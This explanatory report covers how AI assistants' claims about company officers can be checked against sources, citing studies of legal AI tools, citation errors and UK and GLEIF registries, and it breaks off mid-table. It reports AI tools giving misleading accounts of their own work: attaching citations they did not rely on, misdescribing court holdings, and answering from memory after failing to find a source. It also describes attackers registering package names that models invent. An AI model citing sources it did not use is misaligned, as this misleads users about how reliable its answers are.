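Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarises early experiments that seemed to disagree about how often models rely on memory instead of the text they are given. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) gave models 50 to 100 passages, and reliance on memory fell below 4%. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent passages supporting a false answer, and models followed about 96% of them. Jeripity Venkata attributes much of the difference to the quality of the text, because a swapped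 name may clash with the details around it.

Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Each model saw one sentence stating a false answer. In one condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence. For 100 of the questions, the model was also told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

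| Model | Sentence before the question | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time.

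Following the sentence was a mistake in this experiment, but following a new register entry would be correct. The results suggest that most of these models would accept a retrieved record of Keller's resignation, but they would probably accept an old web page naming Keller as a director just as readily if it were the only text they had.

An assistant that answers from memory and then checks the register is less likely to correct itself than one that checks first. The effect was strongest for well-known facts. After giving their own answers, Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for about 95% of the most obscure subjects but only about 71% of the most popular ones. An assistant may therefore be less likely to correct an outdated answer about who is chancellor than one about who directs a small firm. This is an extrapolation, because the documents in the experiment misstated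 stable facts, none of which concerned a change of office.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, a public database, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. Each post had one holder at a time, and the new holder's term began when the old one's ended. The researchers tested four small open models without giving them any documents, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new holders' names.

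All four models favoured the old name in 53% to 54% of cases, often because the model had not learned the new one. But among cases where a model could produce the new name when the question included a date, it still favoured the old name in 4% to 10% when the date was left out. For heads of state, this rate reached 23.5% in one model.

Putting a date from the new holder's term before the question corrected 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Telling the model to give the most up-to-date fact corrected only 15% to 42%. But the comparison is biased towards the date, because Hossain and colleagues chose the conflicts by finding questions where a similar date cue changed the model's preference.

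The models were also small and had not been trained as chat assistants. When they wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, no method reliably got them to produce the new name. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a model can store both names in its weights than that putting a date in the prompt will make a current assistant give the right one.

### Old and new pages in the same search

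A search can also return both the old fact and the new one. A local newspaper may have announced Keller's appointment, and business directories may have copied it, while only the registrar published the resignation. A model that selects the claim found on the most pages would select the outdated one.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a model reading outdated text often repeats it even when the correction is in the same context. *STALE* (2026) found a related problem in LightMem, a system that stores facts for an assistant to use later. When a new fact arrived, LightMem's search found the old version in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Both versions stayed in storage, so the assistant could later answer from either.

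It is less clear that extra text makes such conflicts worse. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered 100 questions from stored facts. For 74 of the questions, the stored facts included an older, conflicting value, and the retrieved text always contained both values. When the amount of text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, the model lost a net 10 correct answers on those 74 questions and 3 on the other 26. These losses, about 14% and 12% of each group, are too close to support the paper's suggestion that competing versions make a model more vulnerable to additional text.

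A register makes these conflicts easier to resolve because its entries have dates. Ordinary software can apply the conditions on $t$ and $s$ and give the model only the version that satisfies them. A web page may have a publication date, but the date doesn't show whether the page's contents are still true.

### As-of dates, fresh lookups and wording

An *as-of date* shows how old the information is. It takes almost no effort to add, and with one, the user on 12 June would have known that the assistant's copy was a week old. It has to be the date of the copy, because putting the date of the answer on old data makes the data look current. An answer from parametric memory has no usable as-of date. A model's training text spans many years, so the date when training ended doesn't show how old a particular fact is.

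A fresh lookup can correct the answer itself. A lookup on 12 June would have found Keller's resignation, though one on 5 June would not. Lookups take time and require access to the registry, but skipping them when the model seems confident is risky. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector to spot questions where a model's memory held conflicting names, and it performed little better than chance. A simpler rule is to look up every question about who holds an office now, including questions that use "since" or "still". Looking up a known company number also avoids the open-ended web search that caused most of the errors in Suzgun and Zou's audit.

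Questions about the past need fresh lookups less often, but they still need some, because a company may report an old appointment late or the registrar may correct an entry years later.

When the assistant can't do a fresh lookup, it can say that Keller "was listed as a director on 5 June" instead of "is a director". This is a claim about the register rather than about Keller's actual position, so the assistant's copy can support it even if the company was late to report a change. But a reader may take "was listed" as a hint that Keller has left, or ignore the distinction and assume that Keller is still there. It is clearer to add that the assistant has not checked for later changes.

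These remedies work best together. After a lookup on 12 June, the assistant could answer, "No. The register, checked today, shows that Maria Keller resigned on 1 June 2026." If the lookup failed, it could say, "The register listed Maria Keller as a director on 5 June 2026. I could not check for changes since then." A user about to sign a contract with Keller would then know to ask the company.

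## Whether the record supports the claim

An assistant can find the right company's record, check that it is current, and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A record *supports* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the record's contents are true. Computer scientists call this *entailment*. Entailment doesn't depend on whether the record is accurate, so a record can support a false claim if the registry made a mistake.

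A source can exist, cover the right topic and be the text that the model relied on, and still not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that citing a real court decision is not enough, because the decision must also support the statement for the jurisdiction and date in question.

### What one register entry supports

In this invented example, an assistant looks up Maria Keller in the British register in May 2026 and finds this entry: company, Alder Bridge Ltd; role, director; appointed, 04/03/2024; resigned, blank. Its answer could then include any of the following sentences, with the correct company number and a working link.

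| Sentence in the answer | Relation to the entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Keller has been a director of Alder Bridge Ltd since March 2024." | Exact support | The entry gives the role, the company and a start date, with no end date. |
| "Maria Keller, a director since March 2024, runs the Leeds office." | Partial support | The entry contains nothing about an office in Leeds. |
| "Maria Keller became a director on 3 April 2024." | Field copied wrongly | The assistant read a British date in the American order. |
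| "Maria Keller owns Alder Bridge Ltd." | Unlicensed inference | Shareholders own a company, and a director need not hold any shares. |
| "Maria Keller left the board in 2025." | Contradiction | The entry has no resignation date. |

The wrong start date and the departure conflict with the entry, so the assistant has to correct them. The claims about Leeds and about ownership might be true, but they need another source, such as a list of shareholders. When a sentence contains several claims, a checker has to test each one separately.

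### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Much of the evidence on whether records support claims comes from court decisions, which are harder to read than register entries. A judgment describes both sides' arguments and other courts' rulings before stating the court's own conclusion, called the *holding*. A sentence can therefore appear word for word in a judgment without being what the court decided.

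Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents and pass them to a language model. LexisNexis had advertised one of them, Lexis+ AI, as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The other two, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, came from Thomson Reuters. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand so that they could not choose questions to suit the results, then ran the tests between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

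An answer was *correct* if it was relevant and contained nothing false. A correct answer was *grounded* if its citations supported its main statements, *misgrounded* if they did not, and *ungrounded* if it gave no citations for them. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and grounded, and as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They counted refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

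| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when it answered without looking up sources. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it left many answers incomplete. Nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

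Many of the errors came with citations to real decisions on the right subject. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online world Second Life. In the cited decision, the court only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran Second Life.

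To find out how far people agree on such judgments, a further grader marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the first grades. The two grades matched for 41 answers, or 85.4%. Some matches would happen by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.77, which is high, but the graders still disagreed about one answer in seven.

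### Newer tests

LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests, so the 2024 rates are out of date. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI that compare the laws of all fifty American states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

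Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules that existed. Westlaw's tool found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, often because it had found a law on the right topic that did not contain the rule. Asked whether Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support, neither of which authorises the deduction. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the explanations that the other systems received, which may have lowered its score.

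Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports more favourable results. In July 2025, the testing company put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, all higher than a group of lawyers working without AI. But ChatGPT scored six points below the specialist products' average for the quality of its sources. Westlaw and Lexis+ AI were not in the test.

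These figures can't show whether legal tools are improving, because the questions and grading differ. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about the wider literature on legal AI. Current models still make such errors. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

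### Court filings that misdescribe real decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI tools invented or misdescribed. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

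Charlotin's categories in *AI Hallucination Cases* include fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, and Pfefferkorn adds reliance on outdated decisions. A single filing can fall into several categories. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, Charlotin lists ten fabricated decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Charlotin lists three misrepresented decisions but no fabricated ones for *Matter of Matos*, in which a New York court publicly censured a lawyer.

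Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 933 matters in which someone cited a real authority for something it did not support, or 42% of the 2,203 matters then in the database. The true share may be higher, because a quick search can reveal a fabricated case, but finding a misdescribed one requires reading it.

In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a federal case in Pennsylvania, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is a real decision, and the brief gave the correct volume and page. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the decision contains no such ruling. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free lookup that matches citations against more than 18 million others, but it would not have caught this error. Hicks, writing for the organisation,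 states that the lookup checks only whether a case exists.

A careless correction can make such errors harder to find. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief, which then contained invented quotations attributed to real decisions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. A program can search a decision for an exact quotation, but not for a paraphrase, which could be worded in many ways. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

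The number of new cases in Charlotin's database has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. The latest counts may still rise as people report older cases. The mix of errors may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law.

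### Errors in single fields

An answer can also match its source in every detail but one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured such errors in bibliographic entries, which have separate fields such as author, title and year. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for complete entries. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field.

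| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| First author | 91.1% |
| Year | 88.3% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% |
| Volume | 83.3% |
| Title | 80.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% |
| DOI | 75.5% |
| Issue number | 72.0% |

The author score is inflated because the question already contained the first author's name. When Rao and Callison-Burch checked all the authors' surnames, the score fell to about 80%. Most title errors were small formatting differences. About two-thirds of the DOI errors were omissions, which are less harmful than wrong DOIs because they add no false information.

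Errors tended to occur together in the same entries. If fields had failed independently, only about 23% of entries would have been fully correct, less than half the actual figure. A model that found the wrong paper usually got the author, year and journal all wrong, which a reader would probably notice. A single wrong page number is much harder to spot, as is a single wrong appointment date in an answer about Maria Keller.

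In a second experiment, the models revised their entries against records that a program had retrieved by identifier. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, but the test favoured the program because it had also helped to build the reference answers.

### Models as judges of support

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often give a second model the source and the claim and ask it whether the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4.1 this way in their audit of 200 medical claims.

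A model's judgments match human ones fairly well on simple material. Rao and Callison-Burch used a small Gemini model to classify fields that did not match the reference exactly. A person independently classified 521 of them and agreed with the model on 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67. But comparing two page ranges is much easier than comparing a sentence with a long court judgment.

Liu and colleagues tested the harder task of checking claims against the decisions they cite. They planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and added false case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, which could search for the decisions and read them, found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed holdings. It found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because many free copies of decisions lack the official page numbering.

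Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. For Claude Opus 4.8, working in the coding tool Claude Code, the figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the planted errors. Errors are presumably rarer in a court's ordinary workload than in the test, so a larger share of the flags would be false there.

A judge also has to answer "none of these" when no option is correct. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. In each passage, a court cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings the court attributed to that case. Demir added a "none" option to all 5,314 passages and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six general-purpose language models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the passages missing the correct one.

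Demir also tested four *decision models*, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the unaltered ones. The best language model's wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted its answers only if a decision model agreed.

The language models in this test were mostly small, inexpensive ones running with little reasoning, and none could read the cited case. The results therefore show a tendency to choose the closest option more than an inability to check a source.

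### The source cited and the source used

A citation can support an answer even if the model never used the cited source. If an assistant relies on its training to write that Keller is a director and then attaches a link to the register, the reader can still verify the claim. But the assistant would have written the same sentence if the register had shown that Keller had resigned, so the link gives readers false confidence in its other answers.

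Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its text first and added citations in a second pass, leaving out cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. They inferred this from the tool's answers, since the company has not published how the tool works. Some answers repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. For example, one sentence about the powers of courts matched a Missouri ruling that appeared only in the search results below the answer, and the state's supreme court had overruled that ruling on the same point. If they are right, the tool would omit citations where readers most need them.

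ChatGPT was more open about this in Vals AI's test. It sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or law and then answered from memory anyway.

For bibliographic entries, Rao and Callison-Burch infer that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The models got 92.7% of the fields right for famous papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The gap is weak evidence on its own, because search engines also index new papers less well. More direct evidence is that GPT-5 skipped the search for 12% of the famous papers, and the entries it wrote without searching were still 85% correct.

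A better test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes too. Jeripity Venkata did this by giving models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that returns "no record found" supports the claim "not registered" only if the source covers everything in question, the copy searched is current, and the query would have found the record if one existed.

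Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how much the first condition matters. Four models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and a program checked every article of law they cited against an index built from court decisions. With an early version of the index, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later, Ovcharov checked the same answers against a much larger version, and the figure fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. All 54 of the articles missing from the early version were real.

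The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of cited articles that exist and $c$ the share of existing ones that the index contains. Among the failed lookups, the share that concern a real article is

$$\frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)}.$$

If 99% of the cited articles exist and the index contains 80% of those, about 95% of failed lookups are for articles that exist. That share falls to about 9% if the index contains 99.9% of them.

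Even the larger index left four articles unexplained. Two had numbers beyond the end of the legal code they supposedly came from, so they were certainly invented. One was a real article that no court in the index had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been a real article that was later repealed.

Models differ in how they handle a failed search. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the citations by searching elsewhere.

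Official lists compiled by experts have gaps too. The reference answers in Afane and colleagues' study came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers helped build, seemed to have reported 181 state rules that did not exist. When the researchers read the laws, they found that 135 were real and the lawyers had missed them. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so those tools' scores are not comparable with the 92%. STARA also missed some rules because it searched only statutes, and some states put the rule in a regulation.

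Whether a company register is complete enough to support a claim depends on the exact claim. If a search of the current British register by exact name returns nothing, no company on the register has that name now, but Alder Bridge might be registered under a new one. A full list of Alder Bridge's current directors without Maria Keller supports "the register does not list Keller as a director", but not quite "Keller is not a director", because the company may not have reported her appointment yet.

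"Maria Keller has no other directorships" is harder still to support, since it would require searching every country's register, including those that can't be searched by a person's name. An assistant that has checked only the British register could write, "I found no other directorships under this name in the British register today."

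## Whether the registry itself can be trusted

A claim can match a registry's record exactly and still be false. Suppose a fraudster files a form naming Maria Keller as a director of Alder Bridge Ltd (both hypothetical), a company she has never heard of. The company number is real, the entry is current, and it supports the claim that Keller is a director. The earlier checks only compare the claim with the record, so they can't detect the fraud.

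### Authentic, authoritative and true

A record is *authentic* if it comes from the body whose name it carries and nobody has altered it since. It is *authoritative* if the law makes it the official record of the matter. It is *true* if it matches the facts. The following invented examples show that a record can have one of these properties without the others.

| Record | Authentic | Authoritative | True |
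|---|---|---|---|
| An edited screenshot that adds Keller to the register | No | No | No |
| The register entry that the fraudster's form created | Yes | Yes | No |
| An entry that still lists Keller after an unreported resignation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board minutes appointing Keller, before the company tells the registrar | Yes | No | Yes |

An untrue entry can still have legal effects. Until the registrar has given official notice of a change of directors, section 1079 of the *Companies Act 2006* generally prevents a company from relying on that change against an outsider who didn't know about it. If Keller resigned and signed a contract for Alder Bridge the next day, the company might not be able to escape the contract by pointing to the resignation.

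Registration creates a British company, so a fraudster who registers Alder Bridge Ltd with a fictitious director has created a real company. It is then true that Alder Bridge Ltd is a registered company, even though the register's entry for its director is false.

### What Companies House checks

Companies House used to check little more than whether a form was complete. Parliament's Business and Enterprise Committee described these checks as "extremely limited" in its *Thirteenth Report* of the 2007–08 session. One witness replied that missing, late or inaccurate information was itself useful because it revealed a lot about a company. That may help an analyst who studies a whole file, but not someone who wants to confirm one appointment.

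A minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that Companies House had no power to verify whether directors and registered addresses were authentic (James, 2017, *Companies*). Its disclaimer, reproduced in the Law Society of Scotland's *Beware of Companies House disclaimers*, stated that it accepted all information "in good faith". Two reforms have since changed this.

| Period | What the registrar checks | What can still go wrong |
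|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Whether a filing is complete, signed and in the right format | The director may not exist or may not have agreed |
| From March 2024 | Also whether it conflicts with other information | A consistent lie may pass |
| From November 2025 | Also the identity of directors and of people who control companies | A real person may be a front, or the appointment may never have happened |

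Companies House's *Registrar of Companies* (2024) sets out the powers in the second row. The registrar can reject an inconsistent document, require anyone to supply information, and remove material that turns out to be false. Small slips such as "23 Station Roaad" are acceptable, but "32 Station Road" is not if the company is at number 23. The registrar can see the first error on the form, but needs outside information to notice the second. Some filings are entirely false, according to the guidance, including appointments of people who never consented.

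Identity verification works in four steps:

1. A director proves their identity through the government's online service, usually with a passport or driving licence, or through an authorised agent.
2. Companies House issues the director a personal code.
3. The director uses the code to confirm each role they hold.
4. The public register shows that the director's identity is verified for that role.

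New directors have had to do this since 18 November 2025. Existing directors had to do it when their company next filed its confirmation statement, the annual filing in which it confirms its details are up to date. The last of these deadlines fell on 17 November 2026.

*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that only 55% of directors had told the registry that they were verified by the end of June 2026. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a path towards compliance or enforcement. The register holds about 5.5 million companies, so roughly 650,000 had not yet complied. The 12 million in the headline counts appointments, so a person with five directorships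 is counted five times.

The checks have already improved the data. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details. The registry also plans to note missed verification deadlines on the public register but has not given a start date.

An unverified director may still be a real person. In September 2026, a London court convicted three directors and fined them between £80 and £307 in the first cases that the government's Insolvency Service brought under the new rules. According to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), two had acted as directors while unverified and later passed the check. The third was verified but had failed to stop an unverified colleague from acting as a director.

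The identity verification rules don't yet cover limited partnerships or companies that serve as directors of other companies. People who file documents on a company's behalf won't have to verify their own identity until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026).

The registry also depends on its authorised agents, such as accountants, who had verified 783,000 people by the end of March 2026. Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026) lists complicit agents among the common forms of register abuse. By the same date, the registry had suspended 74 agents and ended the registration of 56.

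A verified entry for Maria Keller would show that somebody of that name had proved their identity and that their code was used for the role. Verification makes it much harder to appoint a stranger, but Companies House does not routinely check whether the shareholders or the board validly decided to appoint her.

### False companies and directors

Some people discover they are directors of companies they never agreed to join. Which?'s *Getting Companies House in order* reports that 2,432 people asked the registry to remove such an appointment between April 2021 and April 2022, 59% more than three years earlier. Another 10,387 applications disputed a company's registered address, often an ordinary home.

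Fraudsters also copy whole companies. Between December 2023 and February 2024, Companies House found 786 new companies that it suspected of imitating established restaurant businesses (*Our new powers in action*, 2025). Their names often differed from the real ones by a single character or punctuation mark. The fraudsters typically wanted to open bank accounts or place large orders in the restaurants' names. Companies House eventually removed 2,895 fraudulent appointments and 965 companies, more than it had first identified.

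Name-matching software that ignores punctuation could treat a clone and the restaurant as the same company, but a checker who already had the restaurant's number from a reliable source could tell them apart.

A real company can also file invented accounts. Automarket Europe Limited reported that its assets had grown from £629,000 to £84 million in a year, and Maxell Limited reported turnover of £440 million despite no evidence that it had traded. Companies House's *Collaborating with the Insolvency Service to tackle economic crime* (2025) includes both in a group of companies whose accounts misused the names of legitimate accountancy firms. The High Court in Manchester agreed to shut the companies down. Before the shutdown, an assistant asked about Maxell's turnover could have cited the correct company name, company number and filing, and still given a fictitious figure.

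Identity checks should keep many fictitious directors out of the registry. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions entries for Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. More plausible false names are a bigger problem because nobody notices them.

The checks are less effective against real people who act as fronts. ICAEW's *Corporate cuckooing highlights flaws in Companies House reform* describes two companies, DT Care and Amolin Solution, that charged pensioners for computer repairs they didn't need. Investigators believed the companies operated from India, but the registered directors were very elderly. Such directors have genuine identities and could pass a check if someone persuaded or tricked them into taking it.

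Registries can also introduce errors through their own software. In March 2026, Companies House learned of a flaw in its online filing service that had been there since an update in October 2025. A logged-in user may have been able to file a change of director for someone else's company. Companies House (2026) said on 18 March that it had no reports of anyone misusing the flaw, though its investigation was continuing. An unauthorised entry would have looked genuine to anyone searching the register.

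It is hard to estimate how much of the register is false. In June 2026, Companies House reported that it had removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024. That equals nearly 3% of the companies on the register, but it isn't an error rate, because it counts problems the registry has fixed and leaves out those it hasn't found.

In *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, the software company Shareflo tried to estimate the hidden part of director fraud. It counted companies that had fallen behind on their confirmation statements after the identity rules began, because a company can't file one until all its directors are verified. There were 52,397 such companies on 1 September 2026, and 13,401 of them had caught up by 19 September. Of the remaining 38,996, only 5,321 had evidence that every director was verified elsewhere, which left 33,675 with at least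 one apparently unverified director.

Shareflo suggests that many of these directors can't prove who they are. But some may have abandoned the company, missed the reminders or put off the check, like the two directors convicted in September. Shareflo acknowledges that the figure doesn't show fraud at any particular company, and it is better used to identify companies worth investigating than to count frauds.

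### How the LEI system checks its data

A company applies for an LEI through an issuer accredited by GLEIF. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Primary Document* (2026) describes the issuers' job as validating information about the organisation and registering it. An issuer normally compares the application with the company's entry in its national register. The published LEI record then shows whether the issuer confirmed the details fully, confirmed them partly, or relied only on what the company supplied.

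A company has to renew its LEI every year, which gives the issuer a reason to check the details again. A LAPSED status is therefore a sign that nobody has checked the data recently. A British company number has no equivalent status, but an overdue confirmation statement is a similar sign.

GLEIF also regularly publishes data-quality scores based on automated tests of the records. These tests can find a missing field or dates in the wrong order, but they can't establish that a business is real. A high score is therefore better evidence that the records are complete and consistent than that they are true.

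The main weakness is that the LEI system often relies on the register a checker would consult anyway. If the British register has the wrong address for Alder Bridge and an LEI issuer copies it, a checker who finds that address in both places still has only one source. Disagreement is more informative because the checker at least knows where to look. Two views of American parent-company data, for example, showed 64.9% agreement, and a checker could investigate the mismatches.

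### When someone registers a name that a model invented

Some registries, such as the public indexes that programmers use to download software packages, let anyone claim an unused name. If a language model recommends a package that doesn't exist, a lookup will fail today but may succeed next month if somebody registers the name. If that person is an attacker, a programmer who follows the model's advice could install harmful code.

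In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often this opportunity arises. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript, and looked up every package the models recommended. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% from open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

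An attacker could do little with names that appeared only once. To test whether invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The models tested are now old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The check is weak whatever the exact rate, because an attacker needs only one repeated name.

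A record's existence proves less when outsiders can choose its identifier. If an assistant invents a company name, such as Alder Bridge Ltd, anyone can then try to register it. An invented company number is much safer because an applicant can't ask for a particular one.

The registration date helps expose a recently claimed name. If an assistant says a package has been widely used for years but the index shows that it appeared last week, the record contradicts the description. The checker should also look at who published the package or, for a company, at the business and people behind the name, because a result of "found" or "not found" includes none of these details.

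### Signed credentials and the verifiable LEI

A digital signature is another way to find out where a statement comes from. It uses two linked keys, which are long numbers. The owner signs with a *private key*, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching *public key*. If someone changes even one character of the signed text, the check fails.

A *credential* is a signed statement about a person or organisation, such as the role someone holds in a company. GLEIF's version is the *verifiable LEI*, or vLEI. Suppose that Alder Bridge has an LEI and wants a credential for Maria Keller as a director. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the process for a company with more than one authorised signer or employee:

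1. GLEIF qualifies an issuer and gives it a credential of its own. The issuer has to qualify again every year.
2. The issuer gives Alder Bridge a credential that contains the company's LEI.
3. A representative of Alder Bridge confirms Keller's identity and meets her in a live session, usually by video and without filters or avatars. The representative sends a message made for that session, and Keller signs it to prove that she controls her private key.
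4. The company's representatives sign an authorisation that states Keller's name and role.
5. The issuer confirms that the LEI is active and in good standing, looks for evidence of the role, and holds its own live session with Keller.
6. One member of the issuer's staff signs the credential and a second approves and signs it. Keller then signs to accept it.

Each credential refers to the one that authorised it, so software can start with Keller's credential and follow the chain through the company and the issuer to GLEIF, checking every signature. The software needs to trust only GLEIF's public key in advance, but the result is only as reliable as the checks people made at each step.

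### What documents prove the role

The issuer first looks for Keller's name and role in an official public source. GLEIF gives the example of a certified document that the issuer obtains directly from a business registry. If that source doesn't confirm them, the issuer asks the company for documents such as its articles, board minutes or a certificate of incumbency, which lists the people who hold office.

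The company's documents must be certified or notarised, and the issuer can't accept a web page or a link that only the company has supplied. If the issuer still can't confirm the role, it has to refuse the credential. The company may then authorise a different kind of credential, for people with working roles instead of official ones. A verifier therefore needs to check which kind it has received.

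A notary may confirm only that a copy matches the original or that a particular person signed it, so even false board minutes can have a valid notarised copy. The public source is stronger evidence because it is harder for the company to control, but it has all the weaknesses of the register it draws on.

If one of the company's representatives knows Keller well in her role, the rules also let the company limit its own identity check to the legal name on her document. In a company with a single authorised signer or employee, they let the same person request, authorise and receive the credential, which leaves the issuer as the only independent check.

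### Revoking a credential

Late reporting affects credentials as well as registers. If Keller leaves the board, Alder Bridge has to revoke its authorisation, and the issuer then has to revoke her credential. Under GLEIF's *Authorization vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), the issuer can't act on a role credential without the company's instruction. GLEIF checks the issuers' logs for revoked authorisations at least once a day, but those logs can't show a resignation the company hasn't reported.

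A revoked credential doesn't prove that Keller has left, either, because the company also has to revoke it if she withdraws her consent to appear on GLEIF's website. After a revocation, GLEIF deletes her details from the company's page there instead of marking them as revoked, so the page doesn't show who held a role in the past.

GLEIF can also revoke an issuer's own credential. The role credentials that depend on it then remain usable for a 90-day grace period. After that, verifiers have to treat them as invalid, even if every director named in them is still in office.

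### What a valid signature proves

Suppose that an assistant receives a letter with Keller's signature and a valid role credential. The table shows what it could conclude.

| Claim | Does the credential support it? |
|---|---|
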